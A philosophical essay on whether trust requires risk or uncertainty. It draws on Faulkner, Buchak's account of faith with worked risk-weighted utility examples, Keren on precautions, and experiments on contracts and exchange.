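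Paul Faulkner (2016) makes a similar point in his review of Lagerspetz's *Trust, Ethics and Human Reason*. Lagerspetz had criticised him for describing someone who leaves a diary on the desk as trusting their partner not to read it, since it would not occur to a person who trusted that the partner might read it. Faulkner agrees that he would not tell his partner "I trust you not to read my diary", because saying it would suggest that he didn't. But he thinks a third party could truly say it of him. Otherwise, he would *not* trust his partner with the diary, which is surely false. If the description is true, something about his attitude must make it true, and a philosopher can reasonably ask what that attitude is.

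Baier agreed that a truster need not picture a betrayal. She thought that accepting vulnerability could be close to welcoming one's situation, even without the power to change it, rather than being anxious about it or resenting it. On this reading, being at ease with her friend is how the dinner host accepts that he could harm her.

There is some evidence that people experience trust in the way Lagerspetz describes. *Trust in the face of uncertainty* concludes from exploratory interviews that trust and risk are different states of mind, because treating something as a risk takes knowledge and a decision, while trusting does not. Such interviews can show how uncertain situations feel to the people in them, but not whether someone who feels no risk is exposed to one.

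But the dinner host isn't certain in the sense that requires evidence, because she has probably never considered any. Lagerspetz and Hertzberg might say that she doesn't need to. They draw on Wittgenstein's observation that many of our firmest convictions are not conclusions from evidence. A historian could find plenty of newspapers from 1944 that mention the Second World War, but she would not treat them as evidence that it took place, because nobody seriously disputes that it did. The host's confidence in her friend might be like this. But friends do sometimes steal, so an onlooker who knows nothing about this friend has more reason for doubt than the historian's readers.

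So Lagerspetz's point defeats the claim that you must see yourself as taking a risk in order to trust, but not the claim that there must be a risk someone else could see. Pettit's objection does apply to that second claim. If the police officer had also known your friend for thirty years and was as sure of him as you are, neither of you would see a probabilistic risk. There might then be no reason to mention trust, but it could still be true that you trusted him.

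### Faulkner's problem of trust

Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, says that trust is unproblematic if you know that the person you are trusting is trustworthy, and becomes a problem as your grounds for thinking so weaken. By contrast, most arguments about guarantees assume that uncertainty makes trust possible.

He illustrates this with the game that Francesca and George played, which economists use in experiments. In his version, the investor starts with £100, any money she sends is quadrupled, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor sends everything and the trustee splits the £400 equally, they end up with £200 each. If the trustee keeps it all, the investor has nothing.

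The problem arises when three things are true:

1. The investor could end up with the worst outcome, in which she sends the money and he keeps it.
2. They will play only once, so he has nothing to gain from a reputation with her.
3. She knows nothing about what motivates him in particular, but knows that people generally have a motive to keep money.

Under these conditions it seems irrational for her to send anything. Yet Faulkner reports that people generally cooperate in such experiments and expect the other player to do the same.

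The problem is easy to solve in practice. You can arrange further rounds, or introduce a penalty for keeping the money, so that the investor knows the trustee has a reason to pay her back. Faulkner calls this an external solution, because it works by changing the situation. The philosopher David Gauthier thought this missed the point, and wanted to show why it could be rational to cooperate even if all three conditions held. He proposed that rational people are "constrained maximisers", who cooperate with others disposed to do the same and so get more chances to cooperate. Faulkner objects that the investor would need some reason to think this trustee is like that, or that most people are. If she has one, she is no longer ignorant in the way the third condition requires.

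Pettit suggested a different solution. If you rely on someone openly, you show that you think well of him, and since people want others to think well of them, he has a reason not to disappoint you. Faulkner replies that the trustee may want the money more, and that an investor who knows nothing about him can't rule this out. According to the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Victoria McGeer also objects that once trustees realise your show of trust was a cunning way of getting them to behave, they will refuse to live up to it.

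Both proposals try to give the investor grounds for confidence. On Faulkner's view, certainty doesn't rule out trust. An investor who *knows* that the trustee is trustworthy has no problem of trust left to solve, and she can still send the money because she trusts him. If certainty were incompatible with trust, then the better such a proposal worked, the closer it would come to ruling out the trust it was meant to explain.

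Faulkner thinks that knowing a person is trustworthy makes precautions unnecessary, rather than trust. On his account, to trust someone is to do without precautions and be reassured only by the thought that they are trustworthy. For example, you leave your diary out instead of locking it in the desk, or shake hands on a deal without drawing up a contract. This is almost the reverse of the argument about guarantees. A guarantee can make it unnecessary to trust someone, but if you know that she is trustworthy, you can trust her without one.

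The argument is right only in claiming that certainty makes trust unnecessary, and only when the security comes from outside the trustee. An investor who can fine the trustee for keeping the money does not need to trust him. If she instead knows that he is honest, she does not need the fine, but she still depends on his honesty.

### Two ways to be certain of a friend

Someone who thinks that certainty rules out trust could reply that nobody is ever completely certain about another person. Your friend might have a breakdown, or turn out to have been lying to you for years. On this view, you can't imagine Pettit's friend failing, but you can't strictly exclude it either, so there would always be a little probabilistic risk.

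This may well be true, but it shows only that trust and risk occur together in practice, not that trust depends on risk. It also doesn't solve the puzzle about confidence. If you lower your estimate of the chance of betrayal from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, you seem to trust your friend more. It would be surprising if your trust had depended on that last 1 in 10,000 all along. And if certainty about people is impossible, no one can ever have the kind of proof that was supposed to rule trust out, and the argument applies only to guarantees that work in other ways.

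A better reply is that the source of the certainty matters, as it did with the proof that a colleague will repay a loan. Suppose you told a friend a secret twenty years ago and are certain that she will never repeat it. You might be certain because she is loyal. You might also be certain because she has forgotten it, which leaves nothing for you to trust her to do. Or you might be certain because you know a worse secret about her, and she knows that you know it. She could still tell, but you are depending on your hold over her, as the wife in Baier's spy example depended on her threat. You are equally confident in each case, yet it would be very hard to say that you trust the loyal friend no more than the forgetful one.

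Pettit (2004) draws a related distinction between treating someone as reliable and treating her as trustworthy. Treating her as reliable means acting on a confident belief that she will show a certain trait or behaviour, as you might with a careful driver or a competent doctor. Treating her as trustworthy involves taking up a relationship with her, which reliability alone doesn't require. You could be certain that all three friends will stay silent, but the loyal friend is the only one whose silence you are certain of because of how she would respond to your relying on her.

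If we accept this reply, we give up a good deal, including Simmel's view that complete knowledge leaves no room for trust, at least when the knowledge is of someone's character. We can still keep the claim about constraint. If you are certain because something has taken away your friend's ability to let you down, you cannot be trusting her in that matter. If you are certain only because she has a strong incentive not to, you don't need to trust her, though you still might.

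Trust can be present without being needed. Suppose a recording found a month later proves that your friend was telling the truth when she said she had not made the mistake at work. You no longer need to take her word for it. But if you already believed her, there is no reason to think the recording made you stop trusting her, and she would probably care a great deal that you hadn't waited for it.

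## Is trust a kind of faith?

Simmel placed confidence between knowledge and ignorance, but he also thought that trust contains something beyond the reasons for it, which he compared to religious faith. If he was right, people who trust always go a little beyond their evidence, and someone with complete evidence could not do that.

### Simmel's further element

A farmer sows because he believes his crops will grow, and a trader buys stock because he believes people will want it. Möllering (2006), in *The Leap of Faith*, explains that Simmel regarded such beliefs as a weak form of inductive knowledge, because they are expectations that the future will resemble the past. Simmel thought that trust in a person has a "further element", a quasi-religious faith, which he admitted was hard to describe. He called it a feeling that our idea of someone and the actual person fit together, so that we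 rely on the idea without resistance. This feeling "may rest upon particular reasons, but is not explained by them".

Suppose you and your sister share a house and leave the key with the same neighbour. You both know about the sixty earlier trips and agree that the neighbour is honest. On the first night of the holiday you sleep well, while your sister lies awake wondering whether the neighbour is looking through the cupboards. On Simmel's view, you have the further element of faith and your sister does not. Another possible explanation is that your sister worries more than you do.

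Simmel may not have been describing trust between friends. His remarks come from a book about money. In the best known, he says that society would disintegrate without trust, but Barbalet (2019), in a chapter of *Trust in Contemporary Society*, thinks "confidence" would have been a better translation there.

The sociologist Guido Möllering builds his own theory around the further element. One of his examples, taken from a study by Meyerson, Weick and Kramer, is a film crew whose members may never have met but have to depend on each other within hours. They have some reason to trust each other, since a bad film would hurt all their reputations. They also know roughly what a camera operator is supposed to do, and they can start cautiously and take bigger risks as the work goes well. Möllering argues that none of this rules out an incompetent or selfish colleague, so it can't fully explain how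 the crew come to expect good work from each other.

Möllering argues that people who trust suspend the uncertainty. His earlier article, *The Nature of Trust* (2001), describes suspension as bracketing what you cannot know, so that what you do know seems certain for the moment. In *Inviting or Avoiding Deception through Trust?* (2008), he adds that the doubts are still there, borrowing Hegel's word *Aufheben*, which can mean both cancelling and preserving. The crew treat the danger as if it had already been settled in their favour, though it might not be. A crew member who still worries about being deceived can decide to take the chance, but Möllering would say that she is not yet trusting. Suspension is also reversible. In *Why do we trust?* (2006), he writes that people who trust know they may have to bring the uncertainty back in if the facts go against them.

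Simmel's farmer faces the same gap, which weakens this argument. Past harvests don't guarantee the next one, and he sows anyway. If acting without certainty takes a leap, the farmer makes one too, so the leap can't be what distinguishes trust from weak induction. Holton's account of reliance may be enough to explain both cases, since it allows you to plan on something while doubting that it will happen.

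Möllering offers some evidence, including interviews with patients about to have surgery for brain tumours. A review of his book *Trust: Reason, Routine, Reflexivity* objects that the patients recognised only that their trust in the surgeon rested on more than objective certainty, and that Möllering then labelled this "suspension". The interviews suggest that people can trust a surgeon without thinking that success is certain, but they don't show whether the patients were setting aside their doubts or had decided that surgery was their best chance.

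### Faith without proof

Religious writers had been making similar claims about faith for centuries. In the *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas held that a person cannot believe on faith what he sees or knows by proof. Seeing a thing or following a proof of it is enough to make the mind assent, but in faith the evidence is not enough, and the will has to play a part. So a philosopher who has followed a proof that God exists knows it, while his neighbour, who hasn't studied the proof, may believe the same claim on faith.

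Aquinas thought that proof excludes faith, but he did not think that faith requires doubt, because he held that faith is certain. In his terms, someone who accepts one side of a question while fearing that the other might be true has only an opinion. A believer has no such fear, even though he has not seen what he believes, because he accepts it on God's authority. Similarly, you might believe a friend's account of what happened at work, without any doubt, because she was the one who told you.

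Søren Kierkegaard put risk at the centre of faith instead. In *Concluding Unscientific Postscript* (1846), which he published under the name Johannes Climacus, he wrote that without risk there is no faith. Climacus argues that if I could grasp God objectively, I would not have faith. To keep my faith, I have to hold on to the uncertainty, as though I were out over seventy thousand fathoms of water. He also thought that historical research could never produce faith, because faith demands total commitment and research always leaves some doubt.

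Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, describes the philosopher Robert Adams's interpretation of total commitment to a belief as a commitment never to revise it. You would have to treat the belief as certain before you looked at the evidence, and then interpret the evidence in light of it. Adams objected that religious ethics has commonly asked people to be humble, teachable and open to correction, even about their most important religious beliefs. Buchak adds that friendship doesn't seem to require this kind of commitment either. Loyalty to a friend may make you slow to believe a rumour about her, but it doesn't oblige you to decide in advance that no rumour could be true.

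Buchak raises a second problem. Someone who starts out certain would not feel that she was taking a risk, just as you might not if you were offered $100 on condition that water is H₂O. So if Adams has read Kierkegaard correctly, total commitment seems to remove the risk that Kierkegaard thought faith required.

William James avoided this problem by tying faith to action. In "The Sentiment of Rationality", he called faith a readiness to act in a cause without a guarantee that it will succeed. He imagines a climber in the Alps who can escape only by making a dangerous leap. The climber will probably get across if he is confident, but he will probably fall if he dwells on his doubts until he is exhausted and trembling. James thought that in cases like this, faith in an outcome helps bring it about.

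If faith is only a readiness to act without a guarantee, then much trust counts as faith, but so does taking an ordinary business risk, such as opening a restaurant.

### Buchak's account of faith

Lara Buchak, a philosopher who works on decision theory, concludes from how people use the word "faith" that you can't have faith in something you are already certain of. You might tell a friend who is worried about an exam, "I have faith that you passed". Once she has shown you her A, you would no longer say this, though you would still agree that she passed.

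Buchak then asks how faith goes beyond the evidence. One suggestion is that people with faith act as if they were certain. But then they should accept a bet that pays a penny if God exists and costs $1 million if he doesn't, and she is extremely doubtful that religious ethics would recommend taking it.

Her objection is also a problem for Möllering, who describes trust in very similar terms. You may trust your neighbour completely, in the ordinary sense, without being willing to bet your house against a penny that your plants will survive. Möllering could reply that you suspend only the doubts that would otherwise stop you going on holiday. This is plausible, but it makes suspension much more modest. It then means leaving certain possibilities out of one decision, though you might well consider them in another.

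Buchak's own answer is that people with faith stop looking for evidence. Suppose Ann and Erin are each thinking of telling Dan a secret. They have the same evidence about him and the same amount to lose, and both think there is a 90 per cent chance that he will keep the secret. Ann tells him. Erin first asks someone else what Dan is like, gets a good report and then tells him too. Buchak thinks that Ann has shown faith in Dan and Erin has not.

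Her full definition is that you have faith that *X* is true, expressed by an action *A*, if:

1. you do *A*;
2. doing *A* is taking a risk on *X*, meaning that there is some alternative you would prefer if *X* were false, although you would prefer *A* if *X* were true;
3. you would rather commit yourself to *A* before looking at any more evidence than put off the decision until you have looked.

The third condition allows some kinds of inquiry. A Christian can search the historical record for evidence of the resurrection to persuade other people, as long as he will go to church on Sunday whatever he finds. In later papers, Buchak also requires a willingness to carry on in the face of counter-evidence. One example in *Faith and Traditions* is a graduate student who has faith that she will finish her degree and stays on after failing an exam.

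The second condition concerns vulnerability rather than odds. It depends on what you would prefer *if* Dan were going to talk, and you can have that preference even if you are certain that he won't. Your trust in Pettit's friend, whom you cannot imagine failing you, would meet it. Buchak rules out certainty separately, arguing that people don't have faith in certainties. We would need a separate reason to think that trust also excludes certainty, and the exam example doesn't provide one. It would be odd to say "I have faith that you will keep my secret, in fact I'm sure of it", but quite natural with "I trust" in place of "I have faith".

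### When is it rational not to look?

Refusing to look at evidence sounds irrational, and a theorem seems to confirm this. As Buchak explains, I. J. Good proved in 1967 that people who maximise expected utility (the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probability) can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before they decide. They can expect to do better if some possible finding would change their decision.

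Buchak agrees that there is nothing irrational about maximising expected utility, but she thinks it is also rational to give extra weight to the worse outcomes. Buchak (2017), in *Faith and Steadfastness in the Face of Counter-evidence*, uses a rule called risk-weighted expected utility. You put the possible results in order, from worst to best. You start with the value of the worst one and add each improvement in turn, multiplied by a weight that depends on your chance of doing at least that well:

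REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

Here *u*₁ is the value of the worst result, *u*₂ the value of the next worst, and *p*₂ your chance of getting *u*₂ or better. The function *r* represents your attitude to risk. It never decreases, and *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the rule is the same as expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a chance of 0.9 gets a weight of only 0.81, so you are cautious about improvements you might not get.

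Suppose an old friend asks you to go into business with her. You will gain 10 if she is honest and lose 10 if she isn't, and if you refuse you get 0. You are 90 per cent sure that she is honest. You could ring her former business partner first, and the call would cost you nothing. There is a 6 in 7 chance of a good report, which would raise your confidence to 95 per cent, and a 1 in 7 chance of a bad one, which would lower it to 60 per cent. In 70 cases like this, you could expect the following:

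| Report | Your friend | Cases out of 70 | If you commit now | If you ring first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Honest | 57 | +10 | +10 |
| Good | Dishonest | 3 | −10 | −10 |
| Bad | Honest | 6 | +10 | 0 |
| Bad | Dishonest | 4 | −10 | 0 |

The zeros appear because, with *r*(*p*) = *p*², you would turn her down after a bad report and score 0. Going ahead at 60 per cent would score −10 + 0.6² × 20 = −2.8.

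If you commit now, you have a 0.9 chance of improving on the worst result by 20:

−10 + 0.9² × 20 = 6.2.

If you ring first, you have a 67 in 70 chance of getting at least 0, and a 57 in 70 chance of getting 10:

−10 + (67/70)² × 10 + (57/70)² × 10 ≈ 5.8.

So it would be better to go into business with her without making the call. In 70 such cases, calling would prevent four bad partnerships but also six good ones.

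Someone who maximises expected utility would go ahead even after a bad report, because at 60 per cent she still expects to gain 2. Her expected gain is 8 whether she rings or not, so the call neither helps nor harms her.

This case meets the three conditions that Buchak gives for faith to be rational. You are already fairly confident, a bad report would not be conclusive, and you are averse to risk. (The third condition can also be met if delaying would leave you worse off.) In her own, very similar example, Mary is choosing a business partner while Andy, a colleague she has known for years, is under investigation for fraud. She is 90 per cent sure he is innocent, and a guilty finding would lower that only to 83 per cent. With the same *r*, choosing Andy immediately scores 7.1, compared with 7.05 for waiting for the report and 7 for choosing a safer partner.

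The margins are small, and the result depends on how much a bad report would lower your confidence in your friend. If it left you more than about 71 per cent confident, you would go into business with her anyway, and there would be no reason to avoid the call. Now suppose a bad report would lower your confidence to 10 per cent, while a good one would still raise it to 95. For your current confidence to be 90 per cent, the chance of a bad report would have to be 1 in 17. Ringing first would then score about 7.1, and you should make the call. So Buchak's argument doesn't justify ignoring evidence that could settle the matter.

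The reasoning is also strange. You avoid the call because you know a bad report would make you turn your friend down, and you don't want to do that now. But if you got that report, turning her down would be the right choice given your own attitude to risk. You might think this is a good reason to doubt that the attitude is rational.

In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2020) defends the orthodox theory and argues that it can accommodate all the preferences that Buchak's can. Buchak replies to him and to Rachael Briggs, another critic, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. She maintains that people who follow her rule are rational and that the orthodox theory cannot capture their preferences. This dispute matters for faith because, if only the orthodox theory is correct, you never gain by refusing free evidence.

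Even then, faith could be rational when delaying has a downside. In the earlier example, a bad report would lower your confidence to 10 per cent. If you maximise expected utility and ringing first loses you nothing, it is worth about 8.5, compared with 8 for committing now. But if waiting lowers your payoff by 1 whenever your friend is honest and you go ahead, ringing first is worth only about 7.6, and you should commit now. Buchak thinks this vindicates James's observation that postponing a momentous decision is itself a decision.

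Buchak is less sure that hurting the other person's feelings is a further drawback. A wife may be upset that her husband wants evidence of her fidelity, but Buchak suspects the wife's real complaint is that he has less confidence in her than she has earned, or that he doesn't value the marriage enough. If so, Hieronymi's dinner guest was bothered by the doubt itself, and would have been no happier if the woman had kept it to herself and he had found out anyway.

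### Trust as hope

Buchak's kind of faith needs good evidence to start with. In *Lara Buchak replies* (2013), a letter published on the blog Why Evolution Is True, she wrote that faith is not rational without sufficiently high confidence, and that people shouldn't manufacture confidence when their evidence doesn't support it. Therapeutic trust does not meet this standard. If you give your key to the neighbour's teenage son, who has already lost two, you do so despite evidence that he may well lose this one.

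McGeer argues that trust can be rational even when it goes beyond the evidence, because it can rest on hope. When you hope for something from the boy, you treat him as someone who could become careful, and this may help him see himself that way. He looks after the key because he wants to be the person you take him for. McGeer's explanation differs from Pettit's, in which the trustee wants the truster's good opinion. It is closer to James's example of the climber, except that here one person has the confidence and another makes the leap.

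Suppose lending the key is worthwhile only if the boy has at least a 75 per cent chance of keeping it safe. If you hand it over with a warning, his chance is 60 per cent. If you hand it over as though losing it were out of the question, his chance is 80 per cent. You would be right to trust him, even though nothing in his record would have justified it.

You could object that this trust doesn't go beyond the evidence, because these figures give you good evidence that the boy will keep the key if you trust him. But McGeer can reply that a hopeful person doesn't trust because of the figures, and that the figures might change if she did. A boy who found out that you had shown confidence in him only because it raised his chances by 20 points might feel that he had nothing to live up to. McGeer made much the same objection to Pettit.

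Hope can justify only so much. Buchak gives the example of a person who says that her friend has spilled every secret so far, but that this time will be different. This hope is not absurd, since people do change. But without some sign that the friend responds to being trusted, it differs little from wishful thinking, and the person whose secret it is will suffer if the friend tells it.

### Trust as belief

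Many philosophers think that trust is, or at least involves, a belief that the trustee will do what they are trusted to do, and beliefs are supposed to be based on evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates one advantage of this view with a loan. Suppose you lend £100 to a relative who has a terrible record of repaying debts. You might be optimistic that he will repay you this time, but he lost your trust years ago. If trust requires belief, your optimism is not trust because you don't believe he will repay you. This is harder to explain on Karen Jones's view, which treats trust as a form of optimism that doesn't need to include the belief.

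Belief accounts also explain why trust can give you a reason to believe what people say. If trusting a colleague to return your laptop includes believing that she will, it makes sense that you believe her when she promises to. It is less clear why trust should bear on what is true if it is a feeling or a hope.

The main objection to the view that trust is a kind of belief is that the two respond differently to evidence. Judith Baker pointed out that you might trust a friend to be innocent despite evidence of her guilt, and that trusting can require you to ignore such evidence, while believing does not. Therapeutic trust is another apparent counterexample, since you can trust a boy with your key without believing that he will keep it safe. Hieronymi would say that you are only entrusting the key to him.

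Baker's case may be less of a problem than it looks, because someone who responds to evidence can still be very hard to persuade. Suppose you are 99.9 per cent sure that an old friend doesn't steal, and 70 per cent sure of a new colleague. You then hear the same rumour about each of them, one you would be five times as likely to hear about a thief as about an honest person. By the rules of probability, your confidence should drop only to 99.5 per cent for your friend, but to about 32 per cent for your colleague. An onlooker might think you were ignoring the evidence about your friend out of loyalty, even though you gave it the same weight in both cases.

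This can't be the whole explanation. Barbalet observes that people who are committed to a relationship want it to work, and often misread signs of trouble that would make an outsider cautious. If so, trust sometimes distorts how people see the evidence, beyond what their experience of a friend would justify. But this doesn't show that the distortion is part of trust. Parents often overestimate their children's talents, and we don't conclude that having a high opinion of a child is a non-rational attitude.

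It can be hard to tell which side a theory is on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Möllering's leap of faith as an example of a view on which trust excludes belief. Yet Möllering describes trust as favourable expectation towards what other people will do, and it is hard to see how you could expect something without believing it to some degree. Buchak faces a similar difficulty with faith. She says that people with faith "acquiesce" to a claim, because she doesn't want to assume that they believe it. In *Rational Faith and Justified Belief*, she argues that philosophers can't yet agree on how faith is related to belief, because they don't agree on how belief is related to degrees of confidence.

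### Where trust and faith differ

Trust in the thick sense requires a trustee who could betray you, but faith doesn't. On Buchak's account, you can have faith that your car will start or that you will finish a degree, and a car that doesn't start hasn't betrayed you.

Faith also requires more persistence than trust. If you have faith that a friend will collect you from the airport, Buchak says, you won't ring to remind her, and you won't call a taxi when you can't find her. Someone who merely trusts her friend might do either, for instance because she knows that her friend is conscientious but has a new baby and hasn't slept. If the friend has forgotten twice before, a person can stop trusting her without having failed at anything, but giving up faith in her means giving up a commitment.

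Erin is probably the clearest example of trust without faith. She asked about Dan before she told him her secret, so on Buchak's account she did not have faith in him. Suppose the report was so good that she has no doubts about him. When she tells him, she still depends on his discretion, and she would be right to feel betrayed if he talked. It would be very odd to deny that she trusts him with the secret because she first checked whether she should.

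## What happens to trust when people check, bind or control each other?

Suppose a friend borrows your car and promises to drive it straight home after work. You tell him you trust him, then secretly follow him the whole way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case and concludes that the follower no longer trusts the driver. Yet following your friend doesn't remove the risk. He can still turn off at any junction, and because he doesn't know you are there, he is no less likely to. So if following him is incompatible with trust, it must be for some other reason.

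In a related example from Wanderer and Townsend, a parent hires a babysitter and spends the evening out watching her through a "nanny-cam". *On behalf of a bi-level account of trust* (Carter, 2019) uses the example to illustrate a puzzle. More evidence normally improves a judgment, but collecting more evidence about the babysitter seems to spoil the parent's trust. Baier called trust a "fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy beforehand.

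### A reason to leave the camera off

In *Trust and Belief*, Keren explains this by arguing that if you trust someone, you see yourself as having a reason not to take precautions against her letting you down. He calls this a preemptive reason, a term he takes from Joseph Raz's work on authority. A preemptive reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. For example, an order from a legitimate authority gives you a reason to set aside some of the considerations you would otherwise have weighed.

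Keren's main example is a shop owner who leaves an employee alone with a lot of money in the till while she runs an errand. If she turns on the security camera to watch him, Keren says, she doesn't really trust him, even if she believes he is honest and means it only as a precaution. If she turns it on to get footage for training new staff, the employee has no grounds for complaint. If she is so nervous about him that she forgets to turn it on, she isn't trusting him either. So the same action may or may not be compatible with trust, depending on why she does it.

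This also explains why trust resists bad news and yet suffers when people examine it closely. Looking at the evidence is one of the main precautions, so a reason against taking precautions is also a reason against looking. Parents at a show who have heard that their son was crying might say that they can trust the babysitter and should stop thinking about it. If they review their grounds for trusting her, they are no longer acting on that reason not to look. Keren adds that checking can change the other person. Your friend may have been driving straight home partly because you were relying on him, and he may care less about that once he sees you following him in the mirror.

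Someone can have a reason not to take precautions against another person without trusting them. Keren imagines a sergeant whose captain orders him to act as if he trusted a certain private. The order gives the sergeant a good reason not to check up on the private, but he may not trust him at all. Keren therefore holds that trust requires the reason to come from a belief that the other person is trustworthy.

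One objection is that the shop owner does trust her employee and is only being careful because there is so much money in the till. Keren can partly accommodate this, because he thinks trust comes in degrees. If she leaves the camera off when the till holds £50 and turns it on when it holds £5,000, she trusts him to some extent. The case is different if the landlord installed the camera and she can't turn it off. Keren says in a note that someone who has no opportunity to take precautions can still trust, as long as she would be willing to do without them. So the owner could trust her employee despite the camera if she would have left it off, though choosing a safeguard as a precaution may rule out trust.

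Keren's account doesn't clearly require doubt either. The surer the owner is of her employee's honesty, the better her reason for leaving the camera off. Keren says that people who rely on others incur a risk, but his explanation requires only something that a precaution could guard against, and the employee's access to the till is enough.

Checking can also come before trust. Nickel and Vaesen point out that if trust is a moral attitude, you would expect people to assess each other carefully while they are establishing it, and then largely to stop. A couple recovering from the husband's affair might agree that he will leave his phone unlocked for a few months. When his wife looks at it, she shows that she doesn't yet trust him, but looking may be the only way she can come to trust him again, since she can no longer rely much on his word. If she still looks at it every night ten years later,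 the checking hasn't restored her trust.

### Insurance and prenups

Not every precaution seems to show distrust. Suppose you let your teenage daughter drive your car to a summer job and buy extra insurance in case she wrecks it. Carter argues that buying the insurance doesn't undermine your trust in her. The encyclopedia suggests that the insurance limits the harm if she lets you down, whereas following her in another car reduces the chance that she will.

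In the betting model, following her would raise *p*, the probability that she drives as agreed, and insurance would lower *L*, your loss if she doesn't. Either would make lending the car a better bet. If trust were only a favourable bet, there would be no reason for only one of them to conflict with trust.

But the distinction between reducing the chance of harm and limiting the harm doesn't quite separate measures that show distrust from those that don't. A camera the employee doesn't know about won't deter him from stealing. It only helps the shop owner get her money back, yet it still looks like distrust. Carter's example may work so well because car insurance covers hailstorms and other people's driving as well as your daughter's mistakes. She could also have an accident without betraying anyone. A policy that paid out only if she sold the car would be much more insulting.

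Chae thinks even plans to protect yourself can damage trust (*Trust and Contingency Plans*, 2023). She distinguishes them from "paternalistic" plans, which are meant to make the other person behave. In her example, Andy is always late, so when he promises to be on time for dinner at an expensive restaurant, his friend Abby says with a smile, "If you're late, then dinner's on you." Andy is hurt, and Chae thinks he may be right to be, because Abby is treating him as "a variable to be managed" rather than as someone who can decide to keep his promise.

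Her example of self-protection, which she calls a "Plan B", is a prenuptial agreement. Bianca, who is engaged to Ben, asks him to agree to pay her $1 million if they divorce because he was unfaithful. Bianca may only want to be all right if the marriage fails. Chae objects that Bianca is already separating her own well-being from Ben's and that her plan would protect her at his expense, so it has harmed the relationship even if Ben is faithful for the rest of his life.

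This objection does not obviously apply to insurance. The insurer's payment doesn't come from your daughter, and you aren't planning to benefit from her doing badly. Chae is also less worried about Pete and Pat, who work out together how they would divide their property if they divorced. Neither is threatening to punish the other. She thinks that whether their agreement is consistent with trust depends on whether they have promised to love each other for life or only to try.

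It is harder to say how much people should ignore in order to trust. Chae draws on the philosopher Berislav Marušić, who thinks that a sincere promise offers an answer to the question of what the person will do. On Marušić's view, if you weigh the promise as evidence, alongside the person's record and the divorce statistics, you haven't accepted the offer. This is plausible when the evidence against someone is weak. It is less plausible for Andy, who has often been late, or for Ben, who in Chae's discussion has been unfaithful before. Abby probably didn't trust Andy to be on time even before her remark, and if so, the remark revealed her lack of trust rather than causing it. Andy may be hurt either way, so we can't tell from his reaction which it was.

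People can also check themselves. Carter describes a Mr X who, after reading too many books on making deals, overestimates his influence over others. He trusts Mrs Y with some information, and she keeps it to herself. But he would just as easily have told her something that she could have sold for a fortune. He would trust better if he monitored the limits of his own judgment, which wouldn't involve watching Mrs Y.

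### Where could a partner have cheated?

In social psychology, Toshio and Midori Yamagishi (1994) distinguished trusting people from relying on their incentives, which they called "assurance", in *Trust and Commitment in the United States and Japan*. Toshio Yamagishi later illustrated assurance with an imaginary machine, implanted in a person's throat, that makes him swallow a thousand needles if he breaks a promise. If you know about the machine, you can be confident that he will keep his word, but you have learned nothing about his character.

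The Yamagishis thought that close, long-lasting relationships often provide assurance, because anyone who cheats loses a valuable partner. People who depend on such relationships may have less need to trust strangers. In a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents, the Americans expressed more trust in people in general, while the Japanese saw more advantage in dealing with others through personal connections. This fits the theory, but a questionnaire can't show that assurance caused the difference, and people in the two countries may have had different strangers in mind.

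*The Emergence of Exchange Structures* (Peter Kollock, 1994) describes an experiment that varied sellers' opportunity to cheat. It was based on a contrast between Asian markets for rice and raw rubber. Buyers can judge rice on the spot, but the quality of rubber becomes clear only after processing. Rubber buyers and growers tend to form long relationships, while rice often changes hands between strangers. Kollock had small groups of buyers and sellers trade imaginary goods over a computer network. In one version, sellers had to state the quality of their goods truthfully. In the other, they could lie, and buyers found out only after paying.

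When sellers could lie, traders were more likely to stay with the same partners, cared more about reputations, and rated their regular partners as more trustworthy. Selection may partly explain this, since buyers could leave sellers who cheated them, and the regular partners were the ones who had been honest. The result therefore shows that people came to trust particular partners when those partners had a chance to prove themselves, not that risk makes people more trusting in general.

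Linda Molm, Nobuyuki Takahashi and Gretchen Peterson (2000), in *Risk and Trust in Social Exchange*, compared two ways of exchanging benefits. In negotiated exchange, two people agreed on binding terms. In reciprocal exchange, each gave the other something without knowing whether the other would give anything back. Nickel and Vaesen note that the experimenters asked people how much they trusted their partners and how committed they felt to them, instead of inferring trust from cooperation as many others have done. Trust and commitment were both higher in reciprocal exchange. A partner's good behaviour also had a greater effect on trust when no agreement had forced it.

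A calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose that 60 of every 100 partners are honest and always share, and the other 40 share half the time when free to choose. One of the 100 then freely shares with you three times in a row. All 60 honest partners would do that, but only about 5 of the other 40 (an eighth) would, so the chance that he is honest is now 60 in 65, or about 92 per cent. If a binding agreement had forced him to share, all 100 would have done the same, and the chance that he is honest would still be 60 per cent.

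Binding agreements also protect people from discovering that a partner is dishonest. Without the agreement in this example, a single refusal to share would show that the partner was not honest, but the other person would lose something in finding out. Someone who will deal with a partner only once may reasonably prefer the agreement. It is less attractive if she expects to need him later, when no agreement applies.

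Nickel and Vaesen mention that such results can also be described using a distinction by the psychologist Daniel McAllister. Negotiated exchange may produce "cognition-based" trust, an estimate of reliability that people abandon when it turns out to be wrong. Reciprocal exchange may add "affect-based" trust, which includes care for the other person and some willingness to forgive an occasional lapse. If that is right, the experiment found two kinds of trust, and saying only that one group had more trust is misleading. The calculation above covers only the estimate of reliability and leaves out forgiveness.

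In *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust*, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan (2002) report two studies in which people played a series of trust games, at first with the option of using contracts and later without it. Some of the contracts were binding, and others were unenforceable statements of what each side intended to do. People trusted their partners less after binding contracts were removed than after non-binding ones were.

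Malhotra and Murnighan explain this by what people thought had caused the cooperation. People credited a binding contract for their partner's cooperation because he had no choice, but they could credit the partner himself when the contract was non-binding. Non-binding contracts may therefore have helped both by making it clear what each side expected and by leaving room to cheat. However, these were short games for small sums. Two firms with a twenty-year contract can learn a great deal about each other from what happens in situations the contract doesn't cover.

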